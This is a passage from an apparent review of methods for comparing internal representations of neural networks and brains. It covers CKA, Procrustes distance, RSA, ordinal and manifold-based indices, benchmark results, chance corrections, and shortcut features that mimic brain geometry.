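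The recipe also helps with the convolutional layers used in image networks. These layers apply the same filters at every position in an image and output a grid of positions with several channels at each one. If a measure treats every combination of position and channel as a separate unit and permits any rotation, it treats an image with scrambled positions as equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues permit rotations among the channels but only shifts among the positions. This stricter metric also stabilizes with fewer images, whereas the looser one was still rising after 10,000. In general, more flexible alignments need more stimuli, because with few stimuli they can make almost any two networks match.

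With proper metrics, researchers could use standard statistical tools on whole collections of networks. They analysed a database of 432,000 artificial networks and predicted where regions of the mouse visual cortex lie in the anatomical hierarchy from the regions' responses to images.

### Predicting one system from another

Many neuroscientists compare a network with a brain by regression. They fit weighted sums of the network's units to each recorded channel and measure how much of the variation these sums explain. If X is the system to predict and Y is the predictor, the score is

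R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where B can be any table of weights and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

Regression is asymmetric. W predicts X perfectly, but X explains only about 76% of the variation in W, because W has a third direction that corresponds to nothing in X. For X and Z, R² is 1 both ways, even though their geometries differ. According to Williams's essay in The Transmitter, a high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means the two organise the information in the same way.

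A good prediction also does not show that two networks compute the same function. In simulations of networks without nonlinear activation functions, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that regression scores depended mainly on which type of solution the networks reached, rather than on whether their functions matched.

The two approaches are still connected, because geometry constrains, on average, what linear readouts will produce. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates the difference between two normalised tables of inner products to the expected difference between signals decoded from the two networks, and uses that expected difference to set bounds on Procrustes distance.

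Neither regression nor RSA is always better at picking the right model, and which one does better can depend on the version used. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated responses to 200 stimuli, such as reaction times to words, from a model with 20 features. They then made a rival model by replacing five of the features and measured how often each method selected the original. When the response was a weighted sum of the features, regression beat the version of RSA that used correlation distances and ranks, but not the version that used Pearson's r. When the response was an S-shaped function of the stimuli's geometry, RSA beat regression with correlation distances but not with Euclidean distances.

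Gao and colleagues also tested fitted versions of RSA on simulated brain scans. Fitting weights to the features raised the scores of both the true model and its rival, so it did not consistently help distinguish them. The same problem could affect any flexible comparison, since a higher score for the best model is of little use if the other models gain just as much.

### Comparing only the order of distances

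*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that use only the order of distances. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) takes one stimulus as an anchor and checks which of two others is closer to it. The score is the fraction of all such triplets for which the two networks give the same result. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) takes four different stimuli and checks whether the first two are closer together than the last two. Both indices count a tie as a third possible result.

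In X, the distances from A to B, C and D are 3, 4 and 5, and in Z they are 3, 1 and 3.16. B is closer to A than C is in X, but C is closer in Z. In both networks, B and C are closer to A than D is. Two of the three comparisons therefore match, and the same is true for every other anchor, so the TSI is 2/3. It is 1 for X and Y and for X and W. The QSI is 1 even for X and Z, because with only four stimuli it compares each side with the opposite side and one diagonal with the other, and these pairs are equal in every rectangle.

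An example from Soares and colleagues shows how the TSI and QSI differ. Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large, and the last point then moves to D + 1. Each point still has the same nearest-to-farthest ordering of the others, so the TSI is 1. But the two short gaps, formerly 1 and 2, are now equal, and the QSI drops to 1/3. The drop depends on the point's exact position. If it had stopped at D + 1.01, the second gap would still be slightly longer than the first and the QSI would be 1. An index based on order changes only when one distance ties with or overtakes another.

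These scores are easier to interpret than most. A TSI of 0.8 means that the networks agree on 80% of triplets, and unrelated networks score about 0.5 if ties are rare, regardless of the number of stimuli or units. A few extreme points also have little effect on the scores. If 2% of 1,000 points move, about 94% of triplets contain none of them, so two networks that matched perfectly before the change still score at least 0.94, whereas CKA fell almost to zero in the same test.

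One minus either index is a metric because each network can be described by its answers to the same list of questions, and the distance between two networks is the fraction of answers that differ. The researcher doesn't need to check every question. By the formula in Soares and colleagues' paper, 18,445 random triplets are enough to estimate the TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, no matter how many stimuli there are.

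The baseline of 0.5 applies to entirely unrelated networks, and networks that share only their clusters score higher. In about 16% of triplets of the CAFE face photographs, exactly one of the other two photographs shows the same person as the anchor. Two networks with tight clusters must agree on all of these triplets. If they agree on half of the rest by chance, the TSI is about 0.58. In the same situation, the correlation of distances could be 0.69 or even 0.90, against a baseline of 0. The TSI is thus much less vulnerable to the effect that inflated the scores of Townsend's small face networks.

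With enough stimuli, the order of distances can describe a geometry almost completely. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proved that if points fill a connected region ever more densely, the order of their distances determines their arrangement up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. It is enough to compare distances that share an endpoint. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) restates the result for ordinary space and addresses the same question for points on a sphere.

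Soares and colleagues cite an earlier theorem of this kind to support their indices, but its conditions may not hold for real networks. The theorem requires the points to fill a connected region, but a trained classifier often gathers them into separate clusters, which can move a little without changing the order of any distances. It also requires both arrangements to lie in spaces with the same number of dimensions. A network with many more units could add the same amount to every squared distance, which would keep the order but leave the stimuli almost equally far apart, much as in W. Ignoring this added amount helps with noisy recordings, as it does for the correlation of distances, but is a drawback if the distances really are nearly equal.

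### Measuring along the surface

All the measures so far use straight-line distances. The inputs to a network often vary in only a few ways, such as the position and angle of an object, and their activation vectors then lie on a surface in the state space, called a manifold. If the manifold curves, two points may be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like points on neighbouring layers of a rolled-up carpet.

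*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) proposes metric similarity analysis (MSA), a measure that ignores how the surface bends. A metric here is a rule for measuring lengths on a surface. MSA measures how far the internal state moves in each network when the input changes slightly, and repeats this all over the surface, rather than comparing long paths between pairs of stimuli.

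To apply it to X and Z, suppose that the four stimuli are the corners of a continuous sheet of inputs, with coordinates s and t from 0 to 1. X responds to an input with (3s, 4t) and Z with (3s, t). A small step in s moves both networks equally far. A small step in t moves X four times as far as Z. These are the extreme cases, and steps in other directions have ratios in between. The distance between the networks at that input is

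d = 1 − (smallest ratio / largest ratio) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino calculate the ratios from the matrix G = JᵀJ, where J is the table of rates at which each unit changes with each input coordinate. The squares of the ratios are the generalised eigenvalues of the two networks' G matrices. MSA is the average of d over all inputs. In this example the ratios are the same at every input, so the MSA distance is 0.75.

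Rotating or enlarging a network's state space does not change MSA. Enlarging the surface by different amounts in different places doesn't change it either, as long as every direction at a given place grows equally. A one-dimensional surface, such as a line of tones from low to high, has only one direction to compare, so MSA is always zero there and of no use.

Their main test used networks with one hidden layer that sorted points on a square into classes. Networks that start with small random weights tend to learn features suited to the task (rich learning), while those that start with large weights tend to stay close to their random starting point (lazy learning). Rich and lazy networks were almost identical by Procrustes distance, but by MSA they were less similar than networks of the same type that differed only in their seeds. Only the rich networks had warped the surface to gather points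 around the centre of each class.

MSA can thus register differences that straight-line measures miss, but because it ignores bends, it can also miss differences that matter to a readout. Suppose we roll the sheet in X, which is 3 wide and 4 high, into a tube so that its top and bottom edges meet. Steps along the surface keep their lengths, so the MSA distance between the flat sheet and the tube is zero. But A and C now lie on the same point, and no readout could tell them apart. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use a similar tube to prove that two networks can match perfectly on MSA while their scaled Procrustes distance approaches its maximum. They note that a tight roll could avoid the overlap. Even then, a linear readout that could divide the flat sheet in two might fail on the roll, because a flat cut would pass through several layers.

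Ripples cause the opposite problem. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that very small, very rapid ripples in a surface can bring the MSA distance close to 1 even though every point barely moves. In a noisy system, no readout would detect such ripples.

MSA also requires more knowledge than the other measures. The researcher needs to know how the inputs vary and how the network responds to small changes in them, not just its responses to a list of stimuli. For a brain, the researcher first has to fit a model to densely sampled recordings. A set of 92 separate photographs of objects has no obvious surface for MSA to follow, but a dissimilarity matrix can be computed from the 92 responses alone.

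## Testing measures against known answers

The measures disagree about networks X and Z because each one ignores different changes. Researchers can't work out from a list of invariances which of those changes matter in a network. They need networks whose similarity they can establish in some other way, so they can check the measures' scores against it.

*ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), describes two ways to get a known answer. One is to compare networks' outputs, assuming that networks that answer differently should also differ inside. The other is to train groups of networks in different ways, assuming that networks from the same group are more alike. Either assumption can fail. Two networks with the same activity in the layer before the readout may answer differently because their readouts differ, and different training does not always produce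 different internal states.

### Random seeds and deleted directions

The layer-matching test, in which CKA did so well, relies on the second kind of assumption, that two copies of a network that differ only in their seeds are essentially the same. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, started from the same idea and required a measure to have specificity, meaning that it does not react to unimportant changes such as a new seed. They also required sensitivity, meaning that it does react to changes that affect what a network can do.

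A test of specificity compared copies of BERT, a language model with 12 layers. PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity, put the seventh layers of two copies further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did better, putting the two seventh layers closer to each other than to the fourth or tenth layer of their own networks. Procrustes distance was in between and separated layers only when they were four or five steps apart.

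Ding and colleagues tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from a layer, smallest first. The first principal component is the direction in state space along which the stimuli vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. As they deleted components, they tracked how well a linear readout could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy started at 80%, where guessing would give 50%. They counted the damage as detected once the damaged layer was further from the original than two copies with different seeds were from each other.

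| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses so much because it squares the variance along each direction. Suppose one direction in a layer has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting the ten small directions removes half of the total variance, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is √(100/110) ≈ 0.95. Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity, gives √(10/20) ≈ 0.71.

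Ding and colleagues then made the test more general. From a set of layers they chose the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For every other layer they calculated the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and then they correlated the ranks of the two lists. These are some of the results:

| What varied | Where they measured accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
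| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed, in image networks | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

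(PWCCA has no score in the last row because the layers had more units than there were images.)

The misleading sentence pairs share words, but the second sentence does not follow from the first. A hundred copies of BERT that performed about equally well on ordinary sentences scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60% on these pairs. All three measures detected some of that difference, even though the researchers recorded the networks' activity on ordinary sentences. So a new seed can change what a network does, and the differences a measure finds between seeds are not always noise. This weakens the assumption behind the layer-matching test, on which CKA's early reputation partly rested.

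Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance because it was close to the best measure on most tests, but its overall lead was small. For language models, the average correlation was 0.58 for Procrustes distance, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. For image networks, CKA was level with Procrustes distance. No measure was very useful for the tests in the last three rows of the table. In their earlier survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers deleted units from image networks. Procrustes distance and CKA again tracked the change in function better than the CCA measures did.

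### Changing CKA without changing the answers

CKA also reacts to changes that make no difference to a network's answers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the points in a layer far enough can bring CKA close to zero, whatever the direction. If only one of n stimuli moves, the CKA between the old and new arrangements approaches

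1/(n − 1) × |x|² / (average squared distance from the centre) × √q.

Here |x|² is the moved point's original squared distance from the centre, and q estimates how many dimensions the points effectively fill. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, q = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

In network X all four points are equally far from the centre, so the middle factor is 1, and q is 25²/(9² + 16²) ≈ 1.85. Moving stimulus D far away therefore lowers CKA to about 0.45. With 10,000 stimuli that effectively fill ten dimensions, moving one typical point far away would lower CKA to about 0.0003. The next layer's output may not change at all, because its weights may be zero along the direction in which the point moved. Procrustes distance has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since its similarity would fall to 0.58 in X and to about 0.01 with 10,000 stimuli.

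Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They shifted some of the points in its last hidden layer in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA quickly fell to zero, although a single linear classifier could sort both the original and the shifted points with over 90% accuracy.

They also retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers to values they chose. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them all look different. When they made the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, a group of images from a single class had moved away from the rest in the last hidden layer, although the researchers had not specified how the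 network should reach its target.

These experiments show that CKA can change a great deal while a network's answers stay almost the same. They don't measure how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Davari and colleagues accept that some of their changes may be rare in practice, but they cite one natural case, in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the late layers of very large networks.

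They also found high CKA where it should arguably have been low. In the early layers, a network trained on correct labels had high CKA with both a network that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The three networks had very different filters, and their features were not equally useful to a linear readout. High CKA in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

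### Twenty-four measures and six tests

By 2024 researchers had tested only the most popular measures, usually on one or two kinds of network. ReSi covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions among networks that differ only in their seeds. Three others check whether a measure can tell apart groups of networks with different training:

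- some groups learned the correct labels, and others learned partly or wholly random ones
- some groups had an artificial clue in each input that gave away the label, and in others the clue was less reliable or useless
- some groups saw more altered versions of the training data than others

The last test checks whether layers that are further apart in a network also get lower similarity scores.

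The results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image network, show how much the outcome depends on the test. Each cell gives BERT's figure first, then ResNet18's. The figures for labels, clues and altered data reach 1 when every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The figures for the other tests are correlations.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard |
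|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.14, 0.21 | −0.23, 0.06 | 0.17, −0.11 |
| Predictions | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.54, 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Altered data | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.39, 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.55 |

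Jaccard similarity compares only each stimulus's nearest neighbours in the two networks, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Researchers had seldom used it on networks, but it was the best measure overall for images. CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' result. RSA did not stand out.

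Small choices within a measure also affected the scores. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first divide each arrangement by its overall size. On BERT's random-label test, the version that divides by size scored 0.49, and the other scored 0.86. Networks that memorise random labels may therefore differ from the rest partly in the overall strength of their activity, which dividing by size removes.

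The benchmark is good evidence against using one measure for every purpose. Its ranking of measures is less reliable, because every test except the layer-order test uses only the last hidden layer, and the researchers could not fully control what each group of networks learned.

### Agreement with behaviour

Neuroscientists often treat a match between a model and a brain region as a sign that the two do the same job. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, examined which measures support that inference. They used 19 vision models and 20 sets of images. Some sets showed familiar objects in unusual styles or as silhouettes, while others were for new tasks such as sorting faces or flowers. For each task, they fitted a linear readout to a late layer of every model. They then compared the models' answers in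 several ways, including which images each model got right and which classes it confused.

This gave them two tables for each image set, one with the similarity of every pair of models' internal states and one with the similarity of their behaviour. The average correlations between the two tables were:

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
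| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The three measures that preserve the overall geometry followed behaviour most closely. Regression did much worse, probably because it is too flexible. Bo and colleagues note that it can give a high score even when it predicts an untrained network's activity from a trained network's.

The ways of comparing behaviour also agreed with one another more closely than the similarity measures did, with an average correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.58. That supports using behaviour as the standard, at least when people study models for what they can do.

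However, some of the models were untrained copies, which behave very differently from trained ones. A measure can score well in this test just by separating the two groups. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained models by 3.73 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for regression. The correlations may therefore be weak evidence of which measure best tracks smaller differences among trained models, which Bo and colleagues leave to future work. They also used a linear readout, and a readout that relied on a few units could favour other measures.

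### Vowels with a known arrangement

In all these tests, researchers compared measures and took the choice of stimuli for granted. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, varied the stimuli, using vowels because acoustics provides their correct arrangement. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, depend on how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard software can measure both formants from a recording. The distances between vowels on a chart of the two formants form a dissimilarity matrix that does not depend on the networks being compared.

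The researchers used recordings in 15 languages, from Spanish, with five vowel categories, to English, with 28. They tested 27 representations of the sound, including simple spectral features and those from speech models, audio compression systems and untrained networks. For each representation, they averaged the activity for every vowel and used rank-based RSA to compare the averages with the formant chart.

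| Representation | Median score over 15 languages |
|---|---|
| The formant chart compared with itself | 0.99997 |
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.9003 |
| Spectral features, with no learning | 0.8535 |
| Untrained networks | 0.5024 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound | 0.3298 |

The untrained networks provide a useful baseline because they show that an architecture can score 0.5 with random weights, a score that might otherwise look like moderate success. The trained models cover about 80% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, and the spectral features cover about 71%. The trained models' advantage is real but fairly small, so a researcher's other choices could easily have a larger effect.

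Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice of vowels matters by drawing random sets from the 28 English ones, 500 sets of each size. For each set they calculated the gap between a trained speech model and a spectral summary:

| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
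| 28 | 0.059 | – |

Changing the number of vowels moved the average gap by only 0.005. But two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 effect they were trying to measure. If the gaps are normally distributed, about a third of the five-vowel sets would put the spectral summary ahead. Restricting the sets to those about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the standard deviation of the gaps by only a fifth.

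Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that it matters which vowels one compares, not how many. This is true of the average result, but the spread across sets is six times smaller with 20 vowels than with five, partly because any two sets of 20 out of 28 share at least 12 vowels. A larger set is still safer, since a researcher normally has only one set.

Other decisions that researchers seldom report also moved the results:

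- Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised the six weakest representations by 0.1225 on average and the six strongest by only 0.0284, so the coarser grouping flattered weak models.
- Discarding vowels shorter than a tenth of a second moved the gap in Polish from −0.047 to −0.002.
- Reporting each model at its best layer accounted for 46% of the typical margin over the spectral features, which have only one layer to choose from.

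The choice of measure affected the results less than the choice of vowels did. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. This partly supports the worry about Bo and colleagues' test, because easy contrasts with untrained networks made the measures look more alike than they were.

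Rankings of models were mostly stable. Between two random sets of 14 vowels, the rankings of all 27 representations correlated at 0.926, and those of the 16 trained, spectral and formant-based ones at 0.838. With five vowels, the correlation for those 16 dropped to 0.313. Rankings of languages were unstable even when the researchers changed only how they calculated distances, with the new ranking of the 15 languages by average score correlating with the original at just 0.432. A claim that a model captures one language's vowels better than another's is therefore unsafe unless it holds under several reasonable choices of method.

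The sizes of these effects may differ for stimuli other than vowels, and the results on choosing and merging vowels come only from English. The underlying problem is general, because a measure's invariances apply to the dissimilarity matrix, which is computed after the researcher has chosen the stimuli.

### High scores for unrelated data

Linear CKA can give two unrelated systems a high score when there are few stimuli and many units. It compares a table from each system containing the inner products of its responses to every pair of stimuli, including each stimulus paired with itself. The product of a stimulus with itself is a sum of squares, so it grows with every unit. The product of two different stimuli adds positive and negative terms, which largely cancel if the activity is random. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so they look alike.

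Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of unrelated random data. With n stimuli and layers of p and q units, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ √(p / (p + n + 1)) × √(q / (q + n + 1)).

With 1,024 stimuli and a first layer of 1,024 units, random numbers give a CKA of 0.07 if the second layer has 10 units, 0.50 if it has 1,024 and 0.71 if it has 250,000. The comparison between monkeys and humans used 92 images, 674 cells and 316 voxels, for which random numbers would have a CKA of about 0.82. The study avoided such high scores for random data by correlating dissimilarities, which leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average.

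The bias may also affect published trends. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks approached 1 as the layers became wider. Wider networks may really have more similar geometries, but some of the rise could come from the number of units.

Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the averages it subtracts from each row and column, so that unrelated data score zero on average. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the four-stimulus example, the correction lowers the score of X and Z from 0.58 to 0.17 and raises that of X and W from 0.91 to almost 1. For these networks it equals Pearson's r between the squared distances, so it also fails to detect how networks like W differ from X.

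Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects, and on two image networks given the same photographs. They compared the networks with the real recordings, with recordings whose image labels they had shuffled, and with random numbers. Ordinary CKA was high in all three cases. For brain scans, it was only slightly higher with the correct labels than with shuffled ones, and for MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head, it was no higher. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled and random data. With the correct labels, it was slightly positive for the scans and still zero for MEG. A researcher who had only the ordinary scores could have wrongly reported that the networks matched the MEG recordings.

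This correction works only for CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed one for any measure in order to recheck claims that different networks converge. It uses the shuffled labels familiar from RSA, but it changes the score as well as testing its significance:

1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired stimuli.
2. Shuffle the stimulus labels of one network and recalculate the score, 200 times.
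3. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ, so that about 5% of the scores lie above it.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s is above the threshold, and zero otherwise.

The last step assumes that a perfect match scores 1. A CKA of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.83 becomes 0.41, and a perfect match still scores 1. In simulations, the corrected scores of unrelated data stayed at zero for layers of every width, and for CKA the results closely matched those of the debiasing formula.

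The same procedure can correct for picking the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest score, and use these maximums as the baseline. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest score was not enough to correct for the selection.

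Measures based on neighbours need much less correction for chance similarity than CKA does. If each stimulus has ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 stimuli, two unrelated networks share about 1% of them by chance, however many units they have. The CKA of two unrelated layers would be about 0.89 if each had eight units for every stimulus.

An ordinary shuffle breaks up clusters, so keeping each person's photographs together raises the score of two face networks even after correction. Gröger and colleagues point out that grouped stimuli need a shuffle that keeps the groups intact. For the CAFE photographs, the researcher would shuffle the ten people and move all eight photographs of a person together. In the simplified case, where s is the spread of the distances between clusters, setting s to 0.2 would give an average shuffled score of about 0.69 instead of zero. Only a score clearly above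 0.69 would be evidence that the networks arrange the people in a similar way.

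## Whether networks with the same geometry use the same strategy

If a score stays high after the corrections for chance and for clusters, the two networks arrange the stimuli in a similar way. Researchers often go further and conclude that the two systems also work in a similar way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from vision research. In one, researchers found that the dissimilarity matrices of an image network matched those of human visual areas, and concluded that the brain's hierarchy of visual representations results from the demands of recognising objects.

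### What counts as a strategy

A network's computational strategy consists of the features it uses and the steps by which it combines them to get from input to answer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that matters to the task, such as whether an object is round. A network uses a feature if altering only the part of its internal state that carries the feature changes its answers. Two networks have the same strategy if they use the same features and combine them in the same steps, at the level of detail the researcher has chosen.

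Three other kinds of agreement are easy to confuse with this one:

- **Same output.** Suppose the task is to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One network could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, while another looks for duplicates. Their answers are identical but their strategies are not.
- **Same decodable information.** A researcher can fit a readout to a layer and recover a feature that the network never uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann could read one feature with at least 98% accuracy from a network that they had not trained at all.
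- **Same mechanism.** A mechanism is the particular set of units, connections and activity that carries out the steps. Two networks can both sort the list with different numbers of units and layers, just as two calculators can do long division on different chips.

The inference from geometry to strategy has four steps:

1. What the later part of a network can do with a stimulus depends on the geometry of the layer before it.
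2. So two layers with the same geometry make the same distinctions among the stimuli equally available.
3. So the two networks use the same features.
4. So they have the same strategy.

### What a readout can get from a layer

The best support for the first two steps comes from *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. It considers linear readouts, which calculate a weighted sum of a layer's units. Suppose each stimulus j has a target value zⱼ, such as 1 for animals and −1 for everything else. The best readout has the largest average product of output and target, minus a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, the output for stimulus i is

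outputᵢ = c × (Kᵢ₁z₁ + Kᵢ₂z₂ + …),

where K is the table of inner products from linear CKA and c is a constant. The activation vectors affect the output only through K, which contains the same information as the distances. Two layers with the same distances therefore allow exactly the same outputs, whatever the targets are.

In the four-stimulus example, if c is 1, a readout that separates A and B from C and D gives outputs of −16 and 16 in network X but only −1 and 1 in Z. A readout that separates A and C from B and D gives −9 and 9 in both networks. Both distinctions are available in both networks, but for the same penalty on the weights, the first produces a signal 16 times weaker in Z than in X.

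Linear CKA is the average agreement between such readouts over many random sets of targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the penalty applies to the size of the output instead of the weights, the same calculation gives a version of CCA. A readout can then amplify Z's weak signal without being penalized for large weights, so CCA treats X and Z as identical.

Procrustes distance is stricter. If two suitably normalised layers have a Procrustes distance of 0.1 (the maximum is about 1.41), the average squared difference between their readouts is at most about 1% of its largest possible value. But readouts can agree closely on average even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the differences between the two K tables are spread over many dimensions.

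These results average over all possible targets, but a network computes only a few of them. Two layers can agree on almost every target and still differ on one the network computes. The results also apply to readouts fitted to each layer. Rotating a layer without changing the next layer's weights would preserve every distance but generally change the network's output. Geometry therefore limits what a later layer could compute with the right weights, but what it actually computes also depends on the weights it has.

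A later stage that isn't linear may not depend on the distances in any recognisable way. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted result, so the internal states can look meaningless even though the process is perfectly systematic. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and a trained network is unlikely to work this way. The first two steps of the argument are therefore reasonable for ordinary networks, as long as they are claims about which features are available. The untrained network shows that an available feature may still go unused.

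### Different features with the same geometry

Suppose one network represents only the shape of an object and another only how glossy it is. The stimuli are two round, glossy objects and two angular, matt ones. Both networks map objects of the same type to a single point and place the two types the same distance apart. The correlation between the two networks' distances is 1, although they represent no feature in common.

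Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. They first demonstrate it with two systems with known formulas, both of which take points on a plane as inputs. In the first system, the inner product of two internal states is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and σ is a constant. In the second, it is the cosine of the angle between the inputs as seen from the origin.

One dataset has 50 inputs around the point (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The two centres are 9.9 apart, and the angle between them from the origin is 76°, so both systems separate the clusters and their geometries correlate strongly. In another dataset the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). These are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero and the geometries correlate weakly.

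This demonstration adds little because about half of all pairs in the first dataset lie within a cluster, which is enough to produce a high score. The later experiments, with image networks, are better because they control for clusters.

In the first of these, Dujmović and colleagues trained a network called VGG-16 on photographs in ten classes and measured how far apart it placed the classes. They then added a single pixel to every photograph, whose position depended on the class. In one version of the dataset, the distances between the ten positions correlated at over 0.9 with the network's distances between classes. In two other versions, the correlation was near zero or negative. Networks trained on these photographs relied entirely on the pixel. They classified perfectly when it was present and did little better than chance when it was missing.

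Two further experiments compared such networks with brain recordings:

| System compared with the clue-based networks | Stimuli | Score when the clue's positions matched | Score when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary image network | Photographs in 10 classes | Close to the noise ceiling | Much lower |
| Inferior temporal cortex in monkeys | Photographs in 8 categories | Equal to an ordinary network's score | Lower |
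| Inferior temporal cortex in humans | 92 objects in 6 categories | Equal to an ordinary network's score | Lower |

For the monkey data, the researchers used a white patch five pixels wide as the clue, because the networks had trouble learning from a single pixel in a smaller dataset. They chose the patch's positions to fit the monkeys' dissimilarity matrix. A natural feature would be unlikely to fit a brain recording so well by chance.

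The human experiment is more realistic. The researchers used the 92 images from the earlier comparison of monkeys and humans, and placed the pixels without consulting the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near one another and away from those for inanimate ones, and grouped faces and bodies in the same way. Many natural features could follow this hierarchy. Cats look more like dogs than ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used any one of these features could have a similar arrangement.

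Clusters alone cannot explain the results, because the networks with badly placed clues also separated the categories perfectly but scored lower. The difference came from how the categories were arranged. However, in the two brain experiments the clue-based networks only had to match an ordinary network's score, which may be well below the noise ceiling of the recordings. The experiments therefore show that matching an ordinary network's score is poor evidence that a network uses the same features as a brain, but not that a network relying on one pixel could reproduce everything reliable in the brain's geometry.

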